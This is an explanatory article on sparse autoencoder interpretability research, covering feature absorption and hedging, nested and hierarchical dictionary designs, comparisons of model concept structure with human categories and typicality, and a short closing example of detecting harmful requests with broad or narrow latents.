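Measuring absorption requires a broad concept whose members are known exactly. Chanin and colleagues used spelling, because "short" belongs to "starts with S" as clearly as "robin" belongs to "bird". They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, such as "tartan" and T, then gave it a new word and recorded the activations at that word. They trained linear probes to predict the first letter from the activations, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. Most of the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for this model, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries on two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

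In one dictionary for layer 3, a latent was active on most words that start with S but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to "short" in any capitalisation, was active on that word. Its cosine similarity with the probe for "starts with S" was 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when the experimenters first removed the latent's component along the probe direction. The model therefore did use the fact that "short" starts with S, and the first latent missed the word because of how the dictionary had divided up the concept.

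To calculate an absorption rate, Chanin and colleagues first allow for ordinary splitting, such as when one dictionary had separate, easily recognisable latents for words with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". They add latents to a small probe as long as each one raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found.) They then collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents. For each such word, they estimate the effect of removing each of the other latents. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly along the probe direction and its effect is clearly larger than the second largest. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the full probe classifies correctly.

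This probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents take over together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter information to the end of the prompt, so removing it from the word itself changes little.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, and the rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. At a low L0, the first-letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words that start with their letter. At a high L0, they were active on most of those words but also on many others. The best balance between these errors was at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, though it varied by letter.

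Spelling makes a clean test, but words that start with S have little else in common, so the rates may not hold for concepts such as animals or code errors. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to ordinary meaning, from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one that was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own latent.

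### Why a small dictionary isn't safer

A smaller dictionary has fewer narrow latents that could take over cases from the broad ones. However, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that small dictionaries have the opposite fault. The 100 bird tokens illustrate it if the dictionary has room for only one latent. With the direction b, this latent rebuilds 90 tokens exactly and misses r on the other 10, for a total squared error of 10. If the latent's direction instead tilts from b towards r by an angle θ, and the encoder and decoder both use it, the error is

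E(θ) = 90 sin²θ + 10(1 − sin 2θ)

The error is lowest, at 8.9, when the angle is about 6.3 degrees and the direction contains 0.11 parts of r for every part of b. The best single latent for birds therefore includes a little of the robin-specific direction, which is called feature hedging. Squaring gives large errors more weight than small ones, so the total error falls when the latent fits the 10 robin tokens better and the 90 other bird tokens slightly worse. The sparsity penalty hardly affects this, since the latent is active on the same 100 tokens either way.

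The mixing gets stronger the more often the narrow concept accompanies the broad one. The share of r rises to 0.24 if 20 of the 100 tokens refer to robins, and to 0.62 if 50 do. In an experiment by Chanin and colleagues with artificial data, the narrow feature was present in 20% of the broad feature's cases. The trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the narrow feature as of the broad one, close to the calculated 0.24.

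Hedging can also happen between features that aren't in a hierarchy. Two features that often occur together get mixed unless the sparsity penalty is strong enough to prevent it. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other. For example, a bird latent could contain a small negative amount of the fish feature. A stronger penalty doesn't help in this case.

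To look for hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it, alongside a copy without the additions. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' decoder vectors should lose those parts. Hedging degree is the average size of this change along the directions of the new latents, minus the average along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, it was much higher for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents than for larger ones, but was still above zero at 65,536. L0 affected it much less than dictionary size did. In one dictionary, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to an HTML attribute used mainly to link such style sheets.

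| | Absorption | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Squared error |
| Gets worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Condition | The narrow concept rarely or never occurs without the broad one | The concepts are correlated in any way |
| Effect on the bird latent | Inactive on robins | Direction contains some "robin" |

Changing the dictionary size therefore replaces one fault with the other. In the example, the bird latent's direction is tilted towards robins if the dictionary has one latent, and the bird latent doesn't fire on robins if the dictionary has two. A real dictionary probably has both faults at once, with absorption where a narrow concept has its own latent and hedging where it has none. A researcher who uses the bird latent to detect birds would miss robins because of absorption, while one who adds its direction to steer the model would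 also push the model slightly towards robins because of hedging.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues change the training objective so that one dictionary has to work at several sizes. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has this loss:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α L_aux

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, and the sum runs over m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The last term revives inactive latents.

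Suppose that the bird latent is among the first 2,048 and the robin latent comes later. The later latents don't contribute to the smallest reconstruction, so if the bird latent were inactive on robins, that reconstruction would contain nothing for those 10 tokens, and the error on each would double from 1 to 2. Absorption would still mean 10 fewer active latents, but it would now add 10 units of squared error. Training would favor it only if the dictionary could reduce the error by more than that elsewhere.

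This explains why early latents keep their full range of cases, but the latents don't follow a taxonomic order. The first 2,048 are trained to reduce the error as much as possible, which favours properties that are common and strongly represented. A frequent narrow concept such as "dog" might come before a rare broad one such as "crustacean".

Bussmann and colleagues trained these dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They mainly compared them with BatchTopK, a standard design that fixes the average number of latents per token by keeping only the largest latent values across a batch of tokens. The table gives results at an L0 of 40.

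| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Latents in the nested dictionary also had less in common with one another. A meta-SAE, the second dictionary that Leask and colleagues used to break latents into parts, explained 42% of the variance in the nested dictionary's decoder vectors, compared with 55% for a BatchTopK dictionary of the same size.

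The nested dictionaries explained about two percentage points less variance and took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the model, its predictions were about as good as with BatchTopK, at least at a higher L0. On small models trained only on chess or Othello games, where the true features of the board are known, nested training had no clear benefit and did somewhat worse at a high L0.

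### What SAEBench rewards

Most of these comparisons use SAEBench, a public set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Its tests for absorption and splitting come from the first-letter study, and three others measure how well latents match labelled concepts. In sparse probing, as Bussmann and colleagues apply it, a classifier performs 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, using only the most relevant latent for each. The classifier does badly if the dictionary divides the concept among several latents or mixes it with another concept.

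The other two tests set latents to zero. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all the nurses are women. If the dictionary represents gender separately from profession, removing the gender latents should make the classifier better at recognising professions. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.

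Matryoshka dictionaries scored considerably higher on these two tests than six other designs, including JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses. They also scored highest on sparse probing at a low L0. As dictionary size increased from about 4,000 to 65,000, their scores held steady or improved on almost every measure, while those of other designs often fell.

These tests are better at revealing missing broad concepts than missing narrow ones. Many of the labels are broad, such as the language of a text or its sentiment, and a dictionary scores well if one latent matches each label. A dictionary with a good latent for French text would score just as well without one for medieval French poetry. Missing narrow concepts mainly affect the reconstruction error, where nested dictionaries do slightly worse. The two points of lost variance could include some fine detail, but losing it would hardly change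 the SAEBench scores.

### Balancing the levels

The innermost level of a Matryoshka dictionary is itself a small dictionary, so it is prone to hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that nested training reduces absorption but increases hedging. They propose giving each level's loss its own weight. Hedging adds some of the narrow feature to a broad latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so with the right weight the two effects might cancel. In a toy example with one broad feature and three narrow ones, the effects nearly cancelled when the inner level had a weight of 0.25.

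Chanin and colleagues then trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and made each level's weight a fixed fraction of the next larger level's. A fraction of 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of about 0.32, did better than equal weights or an ordinary dictionary on targeted probe perturbation, splitting and sparse probing. However, higher fractions did better on spurious correlation removal, a test that should measure much the same thing as targeted probe perturbation, and they could not fully explain why the two differed. They don't expect a single set of weights to suit every latent.

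Bussmann and colleagues found that using three levels instead of five improved the model's predictions from the reconstruction but increased absorption. Using ten levels reduced absorption slightly, but predictions got much worse and the latents were harder to interpret. Researchers who use nested training therefore have to choose several dictionary sizes and their weights instead of one size. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee the same features in another training run or at another level of sparsity. A concept's place among the first 2,048 latents is therefore weak evidence that it is more basic in the model itself.

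### Parent latents with their own children

A nested dictionary places broad latents early, but it doesn't record which narrow latents belong to which broad one, and this is hard to work out afterwards. *Tree SAE* (2026) derives that, after training with the usual reconstruction loss, a child latent's encoder is nearly perpendicular to its parent's decoder vector. A robin latent's encoder would then detect what distinguishes robins from other birds but not what all birds share, so comparing it with the bird latent's decoder vector would not reveal that the two latents are related.

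Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the relation into the dictionary. Their design follows the geometry of Park and colleagues, in which a narrow concept is its parent plus a refinement:

x̂ = Σⱼ [ zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ Sⱼ(Vⱼx) ]

The sum runs over the 32 most active parent latents. The first term is the parent's value z times its direction d. In the second term, the matrix V projects the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, where a small sparse autoencoder S activates one of 16 or 64 child latents. U maps the result back to the full space.

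A child can be active only when its parent is, so a robin child can't be active in place of its bird parent. But the dictionary could also have a separate parent latent for robins, which could be active without the bird parent. On the first-letter test, absorption was lower than in a standard dictionary and grew more slowly with dictionary size.

In dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, a parent latent for marriage had children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. A parent for airports had children for US airports, for the word "airport" and for airport size, and a parent for the Bay Area had one for Stanford. The children are narrower than their parents, but most are not kinds of them. For example, Stanford is a place in the Bay Area, and a divorce ends a marriage. The link between parent and child is closer to "occurs within the same topic" than to WordNet's is-a relation.

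Allowing only one active child per parent suits alternatives that exclude each other, such as breeds of dog, but it is a drawback in the airport example, because an airport can be both American and large. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a related design in which several children of one parent can be active at once.

Muchane and colleagues report much better reconstruction with their hierarchical dictionary than with a standard one. The comparison isn't quite even, because each of the 32 active parents can add a child, so up to 64 latents contribute instead of 32. To check for duplicate latents across languages, they also translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active latents on the last token. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 in the standard dictionary, so the hierarchical dictionary had somewhat more latents that work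 across languages.

### High-level as persistent or as more than wording

Some designs define "high-level" without reference to how many cases a concept covers. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, observe that many latents track local details such as the end of a sentence, and attribute this to training that treats every token separately. For them, a high-level property is one that stays the same over neighbouring tokens. Their dictionary has two nested levels, with the first 20% of latents reserved for such properties. An additional loss compares the high-level latents z of a token t with those of the token before it:

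−log [ exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}) / Σⱼ exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}⁽ʲ⁾) ]

Here s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring tokens in the batch, most of them from other texts. The loss is low when a token's high-level latents resemble those of its neighbour more than those of unrelated tokens. The comparison with other texts discourages latents that never change, which would be perfectly stable but useless.

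Bhalla and colleagues tested this on exam questions, using Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Probes trained on the latents were much better than probes trained on BatchTopK or Matryoshka latents at identifying the subject of a question and which question a token came from. They were about as good at identifying parts of speech. The latents therefore represent topics better, but a persistent topic can be narrow. In an article about wrens, "wren" stays relevant for pages, so this design would put it on the high level. It would put "noun" on the low level, even though "noun" covers far more cases, because it may apply to one word and not the next.

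*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by averaging activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens before passing them to the dictionary. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs this average. Cross-Chunk instead predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which the model has processed separately. Predicting a neighbour favours information that both passages share over the exact wording of either. Joint-Chunk does both, using all its latents to reconstruct the chunk's average but only the first half to predict its neighbour's.

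A latent counts as high-level in this study if at least six of ten texts that strongly activate it share a meaning or function, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, explains the pattern. Of 1,000 randomly chosen latents for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, 34.8% passed with Mean-Chunk and 17.2% with BatchTopK. The test doesn't measure how broad a concept is, since a latent for passages about wrens could pass just as well as one for passages about animals.

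Averaging alone should produce this kind of shift. A property of one token in a chunk of 128 has 1/128 of its strength in the average, while a topic present throughout the chunk keeps its full strength. Both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so the higher share of meaningful latents is weak evidence about how the model divides its concepts.

Chunk-level dictionaries can isolate information that token-level ones miss. Wang and colleagues tested latents for backtracking, in which a writer abandons one plan and tries another. They removed cue words such as "wait" from the passages but kept the change of plan. The Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of these passages, while the latents from the BatchTopK and Temporal dictionaries detected fewer than 5%. With the cue words left in, the Temporal dictionary did best across the five kinds of reasoning tested, so its latents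 probably relied heavily on cue words.

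## Comparison with human categories

Designers of sparse autoencoders usually test latents against labels they chose themselves, such as first letters or the language of a text. Psychologists have independent records, mostly from the 1970s, of how people sort things into categories and which members they consider good examples. Researchers can use these records to test whether a model groups items as people do. They can also test whether it ranks the items in each group from better to worse examples in the same order as people, which a model could get wrong even if its groups matched.

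### Sorting 1,049 items

Shani and colleagues found that agreement with human categories rose early in OLMo-7B's training. They also compared more than 40 finished models with human categories. The items come from three classic datasets, from 1973 (48 items), 1975 (552) and 1978 (449).

Most of the models were decoders such as Llama and Gemma, which predict each token from only the text before it. A few were encoders such as BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Shani and colleagues also included Word2Vec, the similar method GloVe, and the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

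They took each word's static embedding from each language model, which is its input vector before any layer has processed it, and its activation at each layer in a neutral sentence of the form "This is a robin." They then grouped the words by k-means, with K set to the number of human categories. K-means assigns each word to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing.

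At each model's best layer, the groups agreed with the human categories with an average AMI of about 0.55. Model size made no clear difference in English. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. When Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models agreed better with the human categories, perhaps because small models see too little text in those languages. Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the best layers of modern models, so word co-occurrence seems to be enough for categories this broad, as Nava and Wyart's results would suggest.

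It is less clear where in the network the categories arise. Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for static embeddings and conclude that the layers improve structure already in the input. But their scores for the separate datasets are much lower, from 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and at most 0.03 for Llama 3.1 70B. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated the test with a similar clustering method and got 0.06 to 0.12 for the static embeddings of eight models. If these lower figures are right, decoders form most of this category structure in their layers.

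The method requires access to a model's vectors, so Shani and colleagues could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The newest models they included date from early 2025, and their conclusions may not hold for stronger systems.

### Typicality in the vectors

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item, such as "robin", and the name of its category, such as "bird". They compared these similarities with people's ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives some of the results for static embeddings.

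| Model | 1973 (48 items) | 1975 (552 items) | 1978 (449 items) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Phi 2 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The 0.38 that the paper's text gives for BERT comes from the smallest dataset. Most decoders stayed below 0.2, and Word2Vec did better than every decoder on both larger datasets.

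Shani and colleagues also report that the layers that separate categories best are systematically worse than static embeddings at matching human typicality judgments. Their tables support this only for some models. Thirty models have scores for both on the 552 items from 1975. Compared with static embeddings, the layer's correlation with human judgments was lower in 15 models, higher in 13 and the same in two. The largest drops were in the CLIP encoders, from about 0.3 to below 0.1, and BERT fell from 0.28 to 0.15. The correlation rose in all four Phi models and the 8-billion-parameter Llamas. For decoders, both correlations are usually so low that the difference means little.

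The table captions also conflict with the main text. According to the captions, the tables show similarity to the centre of a cluster, not to the category name, and higher human scores mean less typical items. Positive correlations would then mean disagreement with people. The main text is probably correct, but anyone repeating the study would need to check.

### Is similarity to a category name a fair test?

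A word's vector records more than category membership. Suppose that a model's vectors have two coordinates, one for how bird-like something is and one for how common the word is. Let "bird" be (1, 1), "robin" (1, 0) and "penguin" (0.6, 0.6). On the first coordinate, the robin is more bird-like than the penguin, which matches human judgment. But "penguin" points in the same direction as "bird", so their cosine similarity is 1, while that of "robin" and "bird" is only 0.71. Cosine similarity therefore reverses the human ordering, even though the model's vectors contain it.

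In Saxe and colleagues' theory, an item's typicality is its position along the dimension that separates one category from another. A closer test would estimate a bird direction from many birds, as Park and colleagues did, and rank the items along it. The weak correlations show that similarity to the category name predicts typicality poorly in decoders, but the typicality ordering could still be present elsewhere in their activations.

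Typicality can also be tested from a model's output, without choosing a direction. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) measured the probability that models gave to the category name after words such as "A robin is a". The correlations with the 1975 human typicality ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. Most of the decoders in the cosine test scored below that range on the same ratings, although the two studies used different models. All the models gave typical members higher probabilities on average than atypical ones, but the difference was smaller than in people's ratings. Misra and colleagues suspect that much of the agreement comes from simple statistics about which words follow which.

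*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) later tested groups of varied versions of each model and found the same kind of effect more widely, with a significant correlation between probability and typicality in nearly every category. According to *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (2024), earlier work on BERT also found some of the exceptions to typicality that people show.

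Typicality effects also appear one level further down, among the kinds of a basic category. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), Italian speakers named examples of such categories, and models had to pick which of two examples came to people's minds more readily. Each example was put in a sentence saying that it is a type of the category, and the more probable sentence counted as the model's answer. Llama 3.1 70B did best, and its accuracy was almost 20% higher when the two examples differed greatly in how readily people named them than when they differed little. The models therefore respond to some of the structure within narrow categories, but examples that people name readily may also be common words, which a model would favour anyway.

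These behavioural results weaken the claim that language models are entirely insensitive to typicality. They do not show that models are sensitive to it in the same way as people, since a model can assign a sentence high probability only because people often write it. People rarely write that either a penguin or a robin is a bird.

### How the compression measure works

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their concepts more than people do. They score a grouping by how much information it keeps about individual items (its complexity) and how widely its members are spread (its distortion):

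L = I(X;C) + β × distortion

The complexity I(X;C) depends only on the sizes of the groups. For N items in groups of size n,

I(X;C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n

Picking out one of eight items takes three bits, or three yes-or-no questions. If the items are in two groups of four, knowing an item's group leaves two bits to find, so the grouping gives 3 − 2 = 1 bit about the item's identity. Four groups of two give 3 − 1 = 2 bits, one group of all eight gives none, and eight separate groups give all three. By this measure, finer categories are more complex, regardless of which items they contain.

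The distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. It is zero if every item has its own group, and usually grows as groups get broader. The constant β sets how much distortion counts relative to complexity. Shani and colleagues set it to 1 and treated a lower L as a more efficient grouping.

K-means clusters of the models' vectors had a lower L than human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models aggressively compress meaning, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve nuance and allow flexible reasoning.

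### Why human categories score worse

This test puts human categories at a disadvantage because it measures their distortion in the model's vectors, which training did not arrange to fit those categories. K-means forms its groups by reducing this distortion, so it would be surprising if human categories did better than k-means with the same number of groups.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. A model places eight animals on a line, with a robin, a wren and a sparrow at 0, a penguin at 3 and four fish at 4. The penguin may be near the fish because texts about penguins often mention the sea. People group the penguin with the birds, but k-means groups it with the fish because it is closer to them.

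| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People: four birds, four fish | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.84 |
| K-means: three birds, penguin and four fish | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 |

Both groupings have two categories and almost the same complexity. Nearly the whole gap comes from how the model categorized the penguin. The gap shows that people and the model categorize penguins differently, but not that people compress less.

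When k-means uses a different number of groups than people do, a lower L isn't guaranteed in the same way, because complexity and distortion change in opposite directions. Both groupings are still scored in the model's space, however. As a control, researchers could take the groups found in one model's vectors and score them in another's. If those groups scored as badly as human categories, a high L would reflect the change of space rather than anything special about people. Researchers could also score both kinds of grouping in a space built from people's similarity judgements, where the human categories would have the advantage.

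The measure also differs from the information bottleneck method it adapts. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes that method as compressing one variable into categories while preserving as much information as possible about a second variable. In studies of colour words, for example, the second variable is the set of colours a listener has to tell apart. Shani and colleagues had no such variable for their 1,049 items, so they relied on how close the items' vectors are in the model. Their score therefore doesn't measure how useful a grouping is for communicating or reasoning about anything outside the model.

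Studies that do use a second variable have come to nearly the opposite conclusion about people. They suggest that human category systems are close to optimal compression, according to Imel and Zaslavsky's summary in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*. Imel and Zaslavsky tested whether language models also develop efficient colour names, by having models learn and pass on initially random naming systems over repeated rounds. The systems became more efficient, as they do with people. However, only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of complexity found in human languages. The other models settled on low-complexity systems with a few broad colour terms.

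This is better evidence that some models favour broad categories than the k-means comparison is, because it applies the same measure of efficiency to people and models. However, it covers only colour, and it shows how models name things when they learn a new naming system, not which concepts they already hold.

Shani and colleagues also compared L with scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, for 13 models trained to follow instructions. The correlation was −0.20 and not significant, which they take as a sign that compression and capability are separate. This is weak evidence, because with only 13 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.39.

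### Sets of active latents instead of vectors

Cosine similarity compares everything in two vectors at once. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to separate a vector's contents into latents, so Bolik and colleagues repeated the comparison using the latents that each word activates. For each pair of words, they divided the number of latents that both activate by the number that at least one activates (the Jaccard similarity). If "robin" activates 60 latents and "wren" 50, with 30 in common, the score is 30/80, or 0.375.

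They grouped the items with K-medoids, a clustering method similar to K-means that needs only the distances between items, and again set K to the number of human categories. The table gives the AMI at each model's best layer. For the Gemma models, the scores come from the dictionaries with the highest L0, roughly 60 to 150 active latents per token.

| Model | Cosine of activations | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
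| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.42 (16k) | 0.46 (262k) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.46 (16k) | 0.47 (262k) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 (16k) | 0.43 (262k) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 (16k) | 0.41 (262k) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 (16k) | 0.44 (262k) |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 (32k) | 0.22 (128k) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 (32k) | 0.30 (131k) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 (65k) | – |

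The latents did slightly better on the three largest Gemma models but worse on the others, with a clear gap on Llama. Overall, dividing an activation into latents did not bring it closer to human categories.

Dictionary size had no consistent effect either. A dictionary 16 times as large gave about the same agreement on Gemma, and one four times as large gave the same agreement on GPT-2 and Llama. If a larger dictionary replaced a general bird latent with one for each species, robins and wrens should share fewer latents, and birds might be harder to group. The results suggest that large dictionaries keep enough shared latents to identify the broad categories, although birds may also share fewer latents with fish and furniture, which would keep the grouping intact.

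L0, the number of active latents, made a clearer difference. For every Gemma model and both dictionary sizes, the dictionary with the highest L0 agreed better with people than the one with the lowest L0 (about 10 to 20). With so few latents active per word, the names of two birds may share little except latents that also respond to other words.

The match with human typicality ratings did not improve. In most categories, the correlations between these ratings and the overlap of an item's latents with those of its category name varied around zero. Bolik and colleagues find this surprising for a tool meant to expose concepts that people can understand. The correlations may be low partly because the researchers recorded only whether each latent was active. A robin might activate a bird latent strongly and a penguin weakly, but the overlap would count both equally. Since typicality is a matter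 of degree, a test that used the latents' values would be more informative.

### When a shovel becomes a yellow shovel

If each active latent in a sparse autoencoder stood for one property, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should activate latents for the colour and leave the latents for the shovel unchanged. Bolik and colleagues first checked that sparse autoencoders can behave this way, using artificial activations built from known features. When two features were present together, sufficiently wide dictionaries mostly represented them with the same latents that each feature activated alone.

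In real models, this often failed. Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 sequences that started with a noun and added up to five adjectives, one at a time. They compared the latents active on the noun itself, so latents on the adjectives didn't count. The lost-latent rate is

R = (latents active on the bare noun but not on the noun with adjectives) / (latents active on the bare noun)

The rate was typically between 20% and 60%. With one adjective, it rose with depth and levelled off at about 50% in the later layers. With all five adjectives, it was roughly 20 percentage points higher. When Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase with the one before it, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

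One possible explanation is that a latent disappeared because the model had finished using it by the layer examined. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun. Most of these had an encoder value near zero at the point of loss, before the step that sets small and negative values to zero. Their directions had faded from the activation and did not seem to be opposed. In Mistral 7B, however, most of the values were clearly negative. The explanation also does not account for the other 40% or so of Gemma's lost latents, which had not been active earlier.

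Feature absorption is another possible cause. Bolik and colleagues doubt it is the main one, because the Gemma dictionaries use nested Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption, and losses were similar in dictionaries of other types. But those other dictionaries all came from other models, so the comparison changes both the model and the dictionary design. Comparing nested and ordinary dictionaries on the same Gemma model would be a better test.

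Interference between directions that aren't quite perpendicular could also push a latent below its threshold. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random latent directions to the noun's activation, which produced losses of similar size in some layers. In Gemma, though, these losses were mainly in the early and middle layers, while adjectives caused larger losses in later layers. They conclude that interference probably contributes but can't explain the whole effect.

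Some of the lost latents may never have represented shovels. A latent could instead respond to a noun that directly follows an article, as in "This is a shovel". Any adjective would switch it off, and later adjectives would change little, which would explain why the first one matters most. A control could insert a word that adds almost no meaning, as in "This is a certain shovel". If that caused losses as large as those from a descriptive adjective, the losses would have more to do with the form of the sentence than with a more specific concept.

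The latents for a narrow description do not include all the latents for the broader one. A detector that relied on a few of the broader description's latents might therefore fail when someone described the object in more detail.

### Do models prefer the basic level?

People usually call a picture of a dog "dog", not "animal" or "beagle". In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested whether models that take images as well as text do the same. They gave 50 images from each of 565 basic categories to Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) and Molmo 7B-D, and asked each model to describe the main subject in as few words as possible. They counted an answer as basic if it contained the dataset's name for the category.

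Llama's answers contained the basic name for 60% of the images and Molmo's for 52%. Sawyer and colleagues take anything above 50% as a preference for the basic level, reasoning that the basic name is the one people use most often. But with three levels, the most common one could account for much less than half of the answers, so 50% is not a natural threshold. They also didn't count how many of the remaining answers used a broader or narrower name. Some of the remaining answers may have been synonyms or descriptions of the wrong object.

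Matching words can also count an answer at the wrong level or miss a correct one. "Passenger plane" contains "plane" but names a narrower category, while an answer of "plane" would not match the label "airplane". The rates can't be compared directly with the near-universal use of basic names in Rosch and colleagues' experiment, because the pictures and scoring were different.

Sawyer and colleagues also asked the models to answer as experts on the subject of the image. The share of basic names fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo. Tanaka and Taylor found a shift in the same direction in human experts, but the models' change is small. The prompt also made the models state their expertise first, and the whole answer was limited to 30 tokens, so some descriptions may have been cut off before the basic name appeared. The reported test statistics for these drops, 77 and 17, look too high. A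 standard calculation from the published counts gives about 14 and 7, which would still be significant if all the images were independent.

People don't always name things at the same level of detail either. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) found that people's choice between a basic and a narrower name depended on what else was in view, how much effort the basic name took to produce compared with the narrower one, and how typical the object was. People were more willing to use narrow names for sweets than for shirts. To compare a model with people fairly, researchers would need to show them the same objects in the same surroundings, for example a beagle alone and a beagle next to a poodle.

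A model's naming preference also may not reflect how it organises its concepts. Captions in the training data usually say "dog", and a model could learn to use the same word even if its activations separated breeds just as clearly. *Machine Generalization and Human Categorization* (2013) lists other signs of the basic level in people, with evidence that children learn basic names earlier and that people name pictures faster at this level. Sawyer and colleagues found no earlier studies of the basic level in language models or vision-language models, and their own study examines only the words in the models' answers.

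A researcher could apply Rosch and colleagues' idea of shared attributes to activations by taking the average similarity within a category at each level and subtracting that category's similarity to the nearest contrasting category. In the earlier example of eight species, where training would separate birds from fish before animals from plants, this difference is 0.07 for animals, 0.8 for birds and 0.4 for a single species. "Bird" is the basic level there because birds are similar to one another and unlike fish. Measuring the same difference with cosines at each layer of a text-only model would show whether one level stands out there too.

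## Detecting a concept with broad or narrow units

Developers who monitor language models often look for broad categories, such as requests with harmful intent. They can detect such a category with one broad latent, several narrow latents, or a linear probe. The best choice depends on how broad the category is and whether new kinds of cases appear later.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, ten of each of ten kinds (weapons, fraud, poisons and so on), and that a dictionary has one narrow latent for each kind. Each latent is active on eight requests of its own kind and on five harmless requests, and no two latents are active on the same request. Flagging requests with one latent detects 8% of the harmful requests, and using all ten detects 80%. In both cases 62% of the flagged requests are harmful, because using more latents increases correct and false detections in the same proportion.

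A single broad latent could do equally well on average. Suppose it is active on 50 harmless requests and on every harmful request of eight kinds, but feature absorption has left it inactive on the other two kinds. Like the ten narrow latents, it detects 80% of the harmful requests, and 62% of the requests it flags are harmful. But if those two kinds later make up 60% of all harmful requests, the broad latent detects only 40%, while the ten narrow latents still detect 80%. The broad latent has the advantage if an eleventh kind appears, because it may be active on those requests when none of the narrow latents are.

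Choosing between the broad and narrow latents is easier when the target is narrow. For a developer who wants to find only requests about poisons, 62% of the poison latent's alarms are correct. Even if the broad latent covers poisons, only 10 of its 130 alarms (about 8%) are about them.

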